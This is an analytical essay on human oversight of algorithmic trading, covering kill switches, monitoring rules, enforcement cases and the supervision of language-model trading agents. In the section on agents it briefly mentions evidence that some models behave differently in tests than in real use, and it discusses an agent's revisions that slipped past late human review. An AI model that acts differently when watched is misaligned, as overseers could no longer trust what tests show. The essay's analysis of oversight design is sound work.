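Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Without that information, an operator who suspects one strategy can only stop all of them. The article does not specify when a firm should cancel orders.

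Firms have understood this duty in different ways. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on 2021 interviews with 19 people who worked for or with UK firms, including three regulators. Several said their firm had a kill switch. Some meant a chain of people who would intervene early, and others meant part of the automated process. One said their firm had none because it did not trade on its own account. That reason looks doubtful, since Article 12 also covers clients' orders.

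None of the interviewees mentioned who had access to the switch. The study suggests that perhaps none of them had ever used one, even in a test, though some may not have wanted to discuss it. The sample of nineteen people from one researcher's professional network is too limited to show how common any of this is, but the interviews do show that people learn little from a firm's statement that it has a kill function until somebody asks what the function is and watches it work.

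One of the regulators considered whether the authorities should have their own kill switch, but doubted that they would notice a fault quickly enough to use it. The argument for one is that a regulator can, in theory, see trading across several exchanges, which a single firm cannot.

A firm that buys its algorithms from someone else keeps all of these duties. ESMA holds the firm fully and solely responsible, and wants the contract to let the firm monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. In practice, an operator should be able to stop the system without phoning the supplier. If one company generates the orders and another executes them, the executing company must comply with RTS 6.

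### The American rule

The US relies more on automatic checks. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let customers do so. They must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains that the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions. Surveillance staff must also receive reports of completed trades immediately.

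| | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Rule 15c3-5 (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers and dealers with market access |
| Automatic checks before orders leave | Yes | Yes, and they are the core of the rule |
| People on watch | The trader and an independent risk function | Surveillance staff, with no second live watcher specified |
| Kill function | Yes | No express duty |
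| Deadline for information | Alerts within five seconds | Immediate reports of trades |
| Deadline for a person's response | None in seconds | None |
| Yearly sign-off | A self-assessment approved by senior management | A certification by the chief executive |

The American emphasis on automatic checks suits fast faults better, because a check can stop an order that no person would catch. The European duty to watch is more useful for slow faults and faults that no limit covers. Both rules set a deadline for getting information to people, presumably because a regulator can measure that, but neither sets one for acting on it.

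The American rule also does not always place the duty on the person who knows the strategy best. When a hedge fund trades through a broker, Rule 15c3-5 applies to the broker and not to the fund. The fund's operator may see that a strategy is holding shares it should have sold, while the broker sees only orders within the customer's limits.

### Recent changes and the AI Act

The core duties have hardly changed since the start of 2025. ESMA's February 2026 briefing interprets the existing rules. In the UK, National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes a proposal to remove short-sale markers from the records required by RTS 6, which would not affect the people on watch. In the US, PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports that a 2025 SEC notice continued the market access rule's paperwork without adding duties.

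Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. ESMA states that this class does not currently include algorithmic trading based on AI. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed yearly and could change. A trading system meant to deal directly with the public may still have to tell people that they are using AI.

This leaves a smaller gap than it might seem to, because RTS 6 applies whether or not an algorithm uses AI. But Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. RTS 6 has no equivalent requirement, even though trading operators work in conditions that encourage this tendency.

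### What the FCA found at ten firms

For its August 2025 review, the FCA chose ten trading firms of different sizes. It read each firm's latest yearly self-assessment of compliance with RTS 6, then asked for data and held meetings.

All ten firms had adequate automatic pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments were generally better than those in the FCA's 2018 review. Some firms had outside auditors check theirs, and some required a senior manager to approve all changes to an algorithm, even minor ones.

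The arrangements for people were less consistent. Besides unclear ownership of controls, the FCA found firms whose compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it effectively. Some of these staff also had a weak understanding of the controls. Some firms' self-assessments left out whole requirements, such as compliance training, and some boards received no information about new algorithms. A few firms that used other companies' algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how they had been developed.

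The 2021 interviews suggest why this is hard to fix. A senior compliance officer thought that very few people outside trading and development could explain, even in basic terms, what each algorithm did. Another said that compliance staff mostly had to go by what the programmer told them. Compliance staff can therefore be formally independent of the trader and still depend on the trading side for almost everything they know about the algorithms. The second officer's remedy was to recruit former traders and programmers as monitors.

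The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and, where it thought appropriate, used attestations, which are formal statements from a firm that it has done what the regulator asked. The FCA announced no fines in the review. The review included no figures for how quickly anyone responded to an alert, so it is better evidence of how firms had organised their oversight than of how well the operators performed.

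### Who paid

Knight's case was the first under the market access rule. The firm paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The charges concerned missing controls, poor testing and a lack of written guidance for staff in an emergency. The SEC did not charge the technician who missed a server or anyone who received the 97 emails.

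One charge concerned the chief executive's yearly certification, which must state that the firm's controls comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out its review. Knight's 2012 certification did not state that the controls complied. Requiring a signature is meant to make a senior person ask awkward questions before signing. The right wording alone probably would not have achieved this at Knight. The review behind the certification had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked, so the chief executive could probably have signed the correct version in good faith.

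Citigroup's UK fines exceeded its trading loss of $48 million. The FCA fined its London firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, for a total of £61.6 million, or about $78 million at the time. The FCA's fine would have been £39.7 million if the firm had not settled. BaFin separately fined Citigroup's German subsidiary almost €13 million, even though the London firm ran the subsidiary's monitoring system.

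The FCA called the firm's real-time monitoring ineffective because it was too slow to escalate alerts. The regulator did not need a deadline in seconds to conclude this, and cited breaches of broad duties to act with due skill, care and diligence, to take reasonable care in organising the business, and to have effective systems for algorithmic trading. A firm whose alerts all arrive within five seconds can therefore still break the rules if nobody acts on them.

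In the third case, which involved no runaway orders, the SEC charged Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades with mathematical models, in January 2025. Employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in certain models could harm clients' returns, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023. In the meantime, according to the SEC, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to penalties of $90 million, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

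An operator watching Two Sigma's orders would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the altered models could produce orders of normal size and price. A record of who changed each model and an alert for unapproved changes would have been more useful. The SEC's case rested largely on the firm having known about the problem for four years without fixing it.

Fines of this kind can correct a bias in the stopping rule. Suppose a needless stop costs a firm $50,000, and a fault would cost the firm $5 million and other traders another $5 million. The firm should stop when the chance of a fault reaches 0.5% if it counts everyone's losses, but only at 1% if it counts just its own. A $5 million fine after every such fault would lower the firm's threshold to 0.5%. If regulators fined only half of such cases, the fine would have to be $10 million. The fine would affect the desk only if managers took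 it into account when they set the threshold.

### What each person can be held to

**Senior managers** have the clearest personal duties in the UK. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, people in the most senior jobs need a regulator's approval before they start, and a written statement sets out each person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can act against that manager, but must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. RTS 6 also requires a firm to designate a senior manager to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.

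According to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, regulators have brought no cases under this duty of responsibility. But separate conduct rules also apply to managers, and in 2023 the PRA used them to fine a former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration. In the EU, national authorities can penalise individuals whom national law holds responsible for a firm's breach. In the US, the chief executive signs the yearly certification, and the SEC can charge supervisors who fail to supervise.

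**Developers** seldom face a regulator over an honest bug. At American brokers, those mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying trading algorithms must register as securities traders and pass an exam, under the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. One of the compliance officers interviewed in 2021 wanted similar exams in the UK. Developers can also face charges for deliberate misconduct. In September 2025, US prosecutors and the SEC charged a former Two Sigma researcher with fraud, alleging that he had secretly altered models to increase his pay. A court has yet to decide the allegations.

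**Operators** in the UK must follow the conduct rules that apply to almost all staff at financial firms, including the duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. An operator who left the desk unattended could clearly breach that duty, but it is much less clear that one who honestly misread an ambiguous alert would. Article 16's requirement for a timely response refers directly to the staff who monitor trading, but the regulators in the Knight and Citigroup cases enforced the duties against the firms.

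UK firms must certify every year that certain staff below senior manager are fit and proper, including those who approve trading algorithms and those with significant responsibility for monitoring their compliance. In October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed to abolish this requirement, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains. FCA-regulated firms would instead check honesty and competence when they appoint someone and whenever they have a reason to. According to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), the regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June 2027 and bring them in about six months later. Ending the yearly certificate may have little effect on how ready staff are to handle a fault, since it never showed how they would respond to one. Firms would also no longer need a reference from a previous employer for these staff, which seems the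 greater loss.

### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that operators often get blamed for failures they could barely control. She compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because operators absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, people had to make sense of confusing information from a partly automated system, and public accounts then focused on their errors.

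Official blame does not always fall as Elish describes. The nearest people in the trading cases were Knight's technician and Citigroup's trader, but the regulators concentrated on the firms, which paid every penalty. The FCA's announcement begins with failures in Citigroup's systems and controls, and mentions the trader's input error only after that. The FCA also criticised the missing hard block and a warning box that the trader could dismiss without reading all of it.

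This is evidence against applying Elish's argument to fines, but it doesn't refute the argument. Most market rules are addressed to firms, so regulators already had a defendant other than the operator. A fine is also only one form of blame. Newspapers and lawyers still call the Citigroup case a "fat finger" error, which blames one person. And a firm can dismiss an operator or withhold a bonus without publishing anything, so public cases may understate how much individuals are blamed.

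The charge against the former Two Sigma researcher doesn't support Elish's argument either. Prosecutors accuse him of changing the models on purpose, while Elish is concerned with people who had little control over what went wrong. Her warning applies better to an operator who correctly closes 98 false alarms in a year and then closes a real one. The records would show a clear alert and a clear mistake, and accounts of the failure could easily leave out the earlier false alarms.

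### Can a duty to watch excuse a bad system?

Ben Green raises a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions. He thinks the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight most of these policies require. Requiring a person to oversee a flawed system also makes the system look acceptable, and lets officials and vendors blame that person when it fails.

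The monitoring research described earlier strongly supports Green's first point. His second point fits trading less well. Citigroup had two monitoring teams, but its regulators still treated the missing hard block as a failure in its own right. RTS 6 also requires automatic limits, testing and a kill function, so a firm can't legally substitute an attentive operator for them. Many of the policies Green criticises have far fewer safeguards besides the human overseer.

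His argument is stronger for the years before an accident. Until May 2022, a description of Citigroup's arrangements would have listed a service desk, an independent controls team and several kinds of alert. These looked like layers of protection, but nobody had tested how an erroneous order would pass through them all. A consultant interviewed in 2021 thought the SEC's reviews focused more on harmful interactions between algorithms, while British reviews concentrated on process. If that is right, British reviews could be especially likely to reward good paperwork.

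Green would require organisations to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. RTS 6 already requires this kind of evidence for machines. A firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages or trades of the previous six months. It must also employ enough staff with the right knowledge and test whether they can reach each other, but it does not have to test whether they would recognise a fault. The simplest improvement would be to add drills with artificial faults to the yearly self-assessment and require the firm to report how many its operators caught and how quickly.

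### The case for a named person

Naming one person for each shift settles who should act and whom everyone else should call. If several people could stop a strategy, each may wait for another to do it. Citigroup's covering desk took over under a general understanding, and nobody on it raised the alarm. Holding only the firm responsible may seem fairer when operators can do little about some faults, but the firm still depends on a person to stop the strategy.

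Shareholders pay for a firm's fine, which may arrive years later, when the people who left a monitoring job vacant or delayed a hard block may have moved on. A senior manager who knows they will be named as responsible for the decision has more reason to fill the vacancy. Senior managers can also change staffing, budgets and limits, which operators usually can't.

An operator can fairly answer for following a stopping rule if the alert was visible, there was time to act and nobody else's permission was needed. The senior manager should answer for whether those conditions existed. If they didn't, naming the operator gives the firm someone to blame without making anyone safer, as Elish warns.

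Personal responsibility can also make operators too slow to stop the system. Suppose an operator considers dismissal for missing a fault 20 times as bad as a reprimand for a needless stop. Under the stopping rule, the operator should stop the system only when the chance of a fault is above 1/21, or about 5%, although the firm's threshold is 1%. Harsher punishment for misses would lower the operator's threshold toward the firm's, but it would also give operators more reason to hide misses. It is better to make the reprimand milder, since the operator's threshold would fall to about 1% if the reprimand mattered only a fifth as much to them. A firm can come close to this by promising not to punish anyone for a stop that followed the written rule, and by reviewing needless stops as a problem with the alarm.

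### Records of inaction

An operator who does nothing may leave no record, unlike one who overrides the system. If a log shows only that the monitor generated an alert at 10:00:00 and the operator closed it at 10:02:50, the operator appears to have stared at it for almost three minutes. A fuller log might show that the alert reached the screen at 10:00:04, below 40 others, and that the operator opened it at 10:02:10. In that case, the alert waited in the queue for just over two minutes, and the operator spent 40 seconds on it.

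To judge the decision fairly, a firm needs several records from the same period.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| What the screen showed, second by second | Whether the operator could see the alert, and what else was competing with it |
| How often that alert had been right before | Whether there was good reason to doubt it |
| The limits and filters in force, and who last changed them | Whether someone else had already hidden or loosened the warning |
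| Who was on watch, and what other work they had | Whether the firm had left enough people to respond |
| Calls, messages and requests for permission | Whether the delay was the operator's or a superior's |
| The reason for closing the alert, written at the time | What the operator believed before anyone knew the result |
| Earlier drill results | Whether the firm already knew that its staff were too slow |

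The law requires only some of these records. American brokers must keep their written procedures and the documentation of each review, and European firms must record who approved each material change to an algorithm. These records help show whether the firm had prepared properly. Article 16 does not require firms to record what was on the operator's screen. Since April 2026, UK firms have had up to six months to tell regulators about changes in senior managers' responsibilities, so a firm needs its own dated record of who was in charge on a given day.

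People who know that the firm lost money can easily misread even a complete record. Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, which asks whether a similarly qualified person would have done the same in the same position. A trading firm can run this test by replaying the recorded screen to ten other operators, mixed in with recordings of mornings when nothing went wrong, without telling them which is which. If eight of them also leave the strategy running, the firm should change the alert before it disciplines the original operator. If all ten stop it within a minute, the original operator has more to explain.

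A firm should also review alerts that nobody complained about. If it reviews only those that came before a loss, it will miss cases where an operator closed an alert for a bad reason and nothing happened. The FCA found that some firms already recheck a random sample of closed market-abuse alerts, and they could do the same with trading alerts. For an operator who closes 98 alerts a year, checking one in five would give about 20 decisions to assess each year, compared with one real fault every two years.

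## Can people oversee AI agents that choose and revise their own trades?

The operators at Knight and Citigroup were watching software that followed rules written by people. Some newer systems use large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. These models can read and analyse news and write instructions. A language model that can also use tools and carry out a series of actions toward a goal is usually called an AI agent. A trading agent may choose which shares to buy and when to sell them, and may rewrite its own rules overnight.

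### When the order is fine but the reason is wrong

Suppose an agent is allowed to place orders of up to $50,000 each. It reads that a drug company has won approval for a new medicine, confuses the company with another that has a similar name, and buys $40,000 of the wrong shares. The order is within every limit, the fill matches the order, and the firm's records agree with the exchange's. The checks that would have exposed the fault in Knight's router would miss this error, because the only mistake is in the agent's reason for the trade.

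An ordinary algorithm can also trade on a bad idea, but somebody wrote that idea down and tested it first, so the operator can compare the day's trades with it. An agent may have a new idea for every trade, so the operator may have no tested idea to compare it with. The agent can usually explain a trade in writing, which helps the operator catch simple errors, such as confusing one company with another. But a language model can also write a persuasive argument for a bad trade, and checking that argument may take as long as researching the trade from scratch.

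Tests also become less useful, because an agent that rewrites its strategy in September is no longer using the one tested in August. Replacing the underlying model could also change how the agent trades, even if its written rules stay the same. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) also mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

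### How far firms use these agents

Professional trading firms mostly seem to keep language models away from live orders. According to Breeden, they mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, though she warns that this could change quickly. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. That figure presumably includes banks whose agents only summarise company reports, so it is consistent with Breeden's claim.

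Research can still shape trades. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed by strategists at JPMorgan that sorts market conditions into four types, each with its own fixed mix of investments. The news site MarketWatch recreated the process with four language models, which sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. It also warned that a model could recognise an episode such as the 2008 crisis even without dates. Firms test ordinary algorithms by replaying past trading days, but this is a weaker test of a model that may have memorised how those days ended.

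The public examples of language models choosing live trades are small and mostly involve cryptocurrency. In one contest, Alpha Arena, six models each received $10,000 to trade crypto futures without human intervention. Naja and colleagues work for Hygentra, which sells AI trading software. The company's four agents placed 483 real orders on a crypto exchange between 21 July and 27 August 2026. The language model chose the asset, the direction and the exit prices, and ordinary code carried out the trades.

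Nobody has a reliable count of AI agents that choose and revise their own trades. Yu, Zhao and Sui examined 11 funds supposedly run by such agents and found that public blockchain records show what an account traded, but not whether a person or an agent decided to trade.

### An agent that needed permission

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes in unusual detail how one person oversees a trading agent. AllPath is a personal system that began running in August 2026 and trades US shares and options at live prices with simulated money. A second account mirrors the operator's real holdings but never sends orders.

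Each strategy is a file containing the reason for the investment, the rules for buying and selling, and two settings. One setting controls whether a rule can trigger trades without approval, and the other controls whether the strategy is active. Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes during trading hours. After the close, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the reasoning and the rules. It cannot place orders during this review or change either setting, so it cannot give itself more authority.

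The software checks three things before applying a revision:

- The strategy has not changed since the agent read it.
- The version number has gone up.
- Only the reasoning and rules are different.

None of these checks asks whether the revision is a good idea. Separate limits on size and number apply to the orders themselves.

From 11 to 27 August, every revision from the nightly review also needed the operator's approval. The agent proposed six, and the operator accepted four. One of those four fixed a serious error in a strategy for buying Nvidia stock, which was meant to stop buying once the holding reached 12% of the portfolio. The limit was written as 12, but the system recorded 12% as 0.12, so the limit would never have stopped a purchase. The agent noticed the inconsistency and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2.

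The agent made the two rejected proposals after chip makers' share prices had risen. The strategies were set to buy at lower prices, and the agent proposed adding purchases closer to the current price. One proposal would also have raised the limit on the size of the holding. Both passed the code checks. The operator refused them, believing that chip shares move in cycles and that the price would come back down.

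These rejections show that a person can object to a revision for reasons the code does not consider, but they do not show that the objections were right. Zhang does not report the account's returns. The operator explained the rejections from memory two to three weeks later, citing a general view of the market rather than a specific fact that the strategy had missed.

The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a proposal. The fastest decision took 11 minutes and the slowest took 80.7 hours, including a weekend. These delays probably used up little trading time, because the agent made its proposals after the market had closed.

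### Five weeks without approval

On the evening of 27 August, the operator changed a setting so that revisions from the nightly review took effect once they passed the code checks. Over the next five weeks, 56 revisions took effect this way, each within about two minutes.

| | Approval required | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Revisions proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
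| Rejected by the code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the operator in advance | 2 | None, because no approval was needed |
| Time until a decision or automatic application | Median of 8.8 hours | About two minutes |
| Added rules that the operator later removed | Not reported | 11 of 19, after a median of eight days |

The agent's 56 revisions covered 20 strategies. It rewrote the strategy's reasoning every time, edited existing rules in 49 revisions, and added new rules in 16. It did not consistently make the strategies safer or riskier. It moved a stop-loss closer to the market price four times and further away five times.

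The operator removed the 11 rules through a separate chat with the agent, where revisions still needed approval. Four of the rules were copies of one rule for selling options. The agent had added it to four strategies on 31 August, and the operator removed it from all four on 8 September, so the 11 removals represent at most eight separate judgements. A removal also doesn't prove that a rule was bad, because the operator may have been reorganising the strategy for other reasons.

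Zhang interprets this as human review happening later. The delay matters because a rule that lasts eight days can trade for about a week, and removing it does not reverse those trades. If approval had been required, the operator could have stopped an unwanted rule before it traded.

The operator rejected two of the first six proposals, which is too small a sample to reliably estimate how many of the 56 in the automatic period the operator would have rejected. The same rate would give about 19 rejections, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, which would mean between 2 and 44 rejections. The market also changed between the two periods, and Zhang does not claim that either arrangement was safer.

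During the automatic period, the operator also received 57 proposals through the chat. They approved 53 and rejected one, while newer proposals replaced the other three. The 98% approval rate among those decided could mean that the operator had already discussed the changes and wanted them, or that they had stopped reading the proposals. Adding a few deliberately bad proposals would help to show which explanation is right.

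AllPath had one more safeguard for the automatic period. If the account fell by a set fraction from its highest value, revisions would need approval again until a person reset the system. The account never fell that far, so the safeguard was never tested. A poor rule could also run for weeks without triggering it, especially in a rising market.

The operator, whose judgement the study examines, is also the paper's first author and helped interpret the results. No money was at stake, and Zhang notes that someone who could lose money might be more vigilant or might override the agent too often. The study covers about seven and a half weeks, so it is best read as a detailed case rather than a measurement of how well people oversee trading agents.

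### The strategies nobody was monitoring

In AllPath's most revealing failure, all four of its live strategies were marked as drafts for several days. The monitoring code checked only active strategies, so it skipped all four and their stop-losses, while every screen showed the strategies as normal. The failure had little to do with the language model's judgement.

The operator eventually found the problem by hand. AllPath now labels unmonitored strategies "not monitored" wherever they appear, and separately shows when the monitoring code last ran. Like any heartbeat signal, that timestamp shows only that the code ran, so it would not have revealed the skipped strategies on its own.

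The rule prevented the agent from switching strategies on or off. This was sensible, but it meant that only a person could have repaired the fault. The agent could be allowed to report an inactive strategy but not to activate it.

The operator found two other faults in the records. The system once displayed the time it sent an order, 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, as the time of the trade. The trade took place at 9:34 the next morning, so the operator was mistaken about it for 17 hours. Another time, the broker's system returned a message that looked successful but contained no order number, and AllPath recorded trades that did not exist. This used up five rules designed to act only once, and someone would have had to reset them before they could trade again.

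### Hygentra's missing stop-losses

Hygentra had a similar failure. Naja and colleagues studied their own company's agents, so they had a commercial interest in the result, but they published the trade records for others to check. The study covers 2,627 positions that four agents closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. About 82% were simulated.

Each position had a stop-loss and an instruction to take a profit at a target price. During a move to new infrastructure, a person changed a setting, and the change prevented the trading software from carrying out either instruction. The problem lasted from 13 to 25 August, and some of the agents' orders during that period were real. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two of those days.

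The agents kept choosing stop-losses, so the records still showed one for every position. Other software, which matched the company's records with the exchange's, closed 30 positions that the normal exits should have closed. An operator who checked only whether each position had a stop-loss would have found nothing wrong. To find the fault, the operator would have had to test whether a stop-loss could close a position, perhaps by using a small artificial position each day.

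The missing exits happened to improve the results. One agent's trade returns summed to 37.0 percentage points with the 30 positions included and 29.6 without them. Excluding them turned another agent's gain of 9.9 points into a loss of 4.7. A safeguard that reacts only to losses, like AllPath's, could easily have missed this fault. If prices had moved the other way, the missing stop-losses might have caused large losses.

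An earlier breach was also hard to detect from profits. Each agent was supposed to hold no more than five open positions at once in a given run. One reached seven, stayed above the limit for 28 days, and finished the study as the most profitable agent. The limit evidently did not work as a hard block in that run.

The limits on losses worked well for most of the study. About 97.5% of the total amount lost on losing trades fell within the declared stop-losses. But the agent that traded most still lost an average of 0.043% per trade. Closing every losing position exactly at its stop-loss would have reduced this only to 0.023%, because the software limited losses on individual trades but could not make the agent choose better ones.

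### The Bank of England on approval and market-wide stops

In January 2026, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for what they called a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (April 2026) rejected that description of the Bank. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was using simulations to study herding, in which many traders make the same trade at once.

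Breeden went further in her June speech, saying that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that requiring a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". CNA took this as a sign that the Bank might want rules specifically for AI. Breeden herself was more cautious, saying only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed", and she left room for people to approve some actions.

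She was concerned that agents in markets might react to the same event in the same way. Suppose 100 firms each have an agent with a 2% chance of misreading an announcement and selling $10 million of shares. If their mistakes are independent, two agents will sell on average, and the chance that ten or more sell is about 1 in 30,000. If all the agents use the same model and make the same mistake, there is a 2% chance that all 100 will sell, for a total of $1 billion. The average amount sold is $20 million in both cases. Each firm's operator would see only one ordinary $10 million sale, so better monitoring at each firm would do little to reveal the problem.

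The Bank is studying this with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. In *Project Logos* (2026), BIS announced a simulated market in which language models manage investment portfolios. BIS plans to compare these models with agents that follow simple rules, look for the causes of similar trading, and test ways to change it. The project began in June 2026, and BIS lists it as ongoing.

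Breeden said this research could also consider whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch in case faulty AI models cause a crash. The Bank had only raised the question and had not proposed a design, although Computer Weekly headlined its article *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

A stop that applied only to AI agents would be difficult to design. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from AI agents, which is not straightforward in a system like AllPath, where a language model revises the rules but ordinary code sends most of the orders. Such a stop could also leave fewer buyers in a falling market, as firms' separate pauses did in 2010.

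Existing circuit breakers stop everyone from trading when prices move far enough, so nobody has to identify which orders came from AI. A new stop for faulty AI would require somebody to decide during a crash that AI had caused it. Knight's staff had trouble finding one faulty router in their own firm, so a regulator could hardly expect to diagnose dozens of agents within minutes. A stop based on price seems more practical, but it would have to last long enough for people to examine the agents' rules. Otherwise, agents with unchanged rules could resume the same selling when trading reopened.

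The Bank's concern continued into the autumn. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also examined how agents at different institutions might interact or respond to similar information in its November assessment.

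### Approve first or review later?

The case for approval in advance depends on what waiting costs. The stopping rule applies here too, with G, the daily benefit of a good revision, as the cost of a needless delay, and L, the daily cost of a bad one, as the loss avoided. If the operator would judge a revision equally well before or after it took effect, approval in advance is better when the chance p that it is bad is high enough:

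**p > G / (G + L)**

Suppose a good revision earns $100 a day and a bad one loses $2,000. Ignoring the cost of the operator's time, requiring approval is then worthwhile if more than about 5% of revisions are bad. At AllPath, the operator removed 58% of the rules the agent had added. Even if only a fifth of those removals corrected a real mistake, about 12% of the added rules were bad. That is above the 5% threshold, so new rules should wait for approval.

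The evidence for approving every edit is weaker. The operator never reversed the agent's changes to a condition, but may not have checked them all. A reasonable policy would require approval for new rules, higher position limits and stop-losses moved further from the market, and let the agent make smaller edits without approval. At AllPath, new rules and looser stop-losses accounted for at most 21 of the 56 revisions, or about four a week. A European firm might need more approvals, because a senior manager has to authorise substantial updates to an algorithm.

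Requiring approval for each order is harder to justify if a person has already approved the rule behind it. AllPath's agent noted that approvals during market hours took about 20 to 120 minutes. One rule was meant to sell shares in the chip maker Micron above $1,050, but after the wait for the operator's approval, they sold for $1,038. Approval can still be useful if an order is unusually large or the price has moved a long way since the rule triggered it. AllPath's approval screen shows that price change, which is probably the most useful fact for deciding whether the order still makes sense.

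The main argument for automatic limits with later review is that approval does not scale well. If a firm had 200 strategies and its agents revised them as often as AllPath's did, the operator would receive about 110 revisions a week. At ten minutes each, approving them all would take more than 18 hours, and approving only the riskier ones would take about seven. With thousands of strategies, even approving only the riskier ones would be impractical. People also tend to check less carefully when nearly everything they see is acceptable.

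If people review an agent's revisions only after they take effect, the review needs a deadline. Otherwise, an unwanted rule may last until someone notices it. A firm could let a revision run for three trading days at a tenth of its normal size, then restore the last approved version unless a person accepts the change. The system should restore the whole strategy instead of just deleting the new rule, because if the agent replaced an old stop-loss with a new one, deleting the new one would leave neither in place.

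The firm should measure each revision against the last version a person approved. If an agent may lower a stop-loss price by up to 2% at a time without approval, ten revisions could lower it by about 18%. A limit on the total change would require the agent to get approval before the price fell that far.
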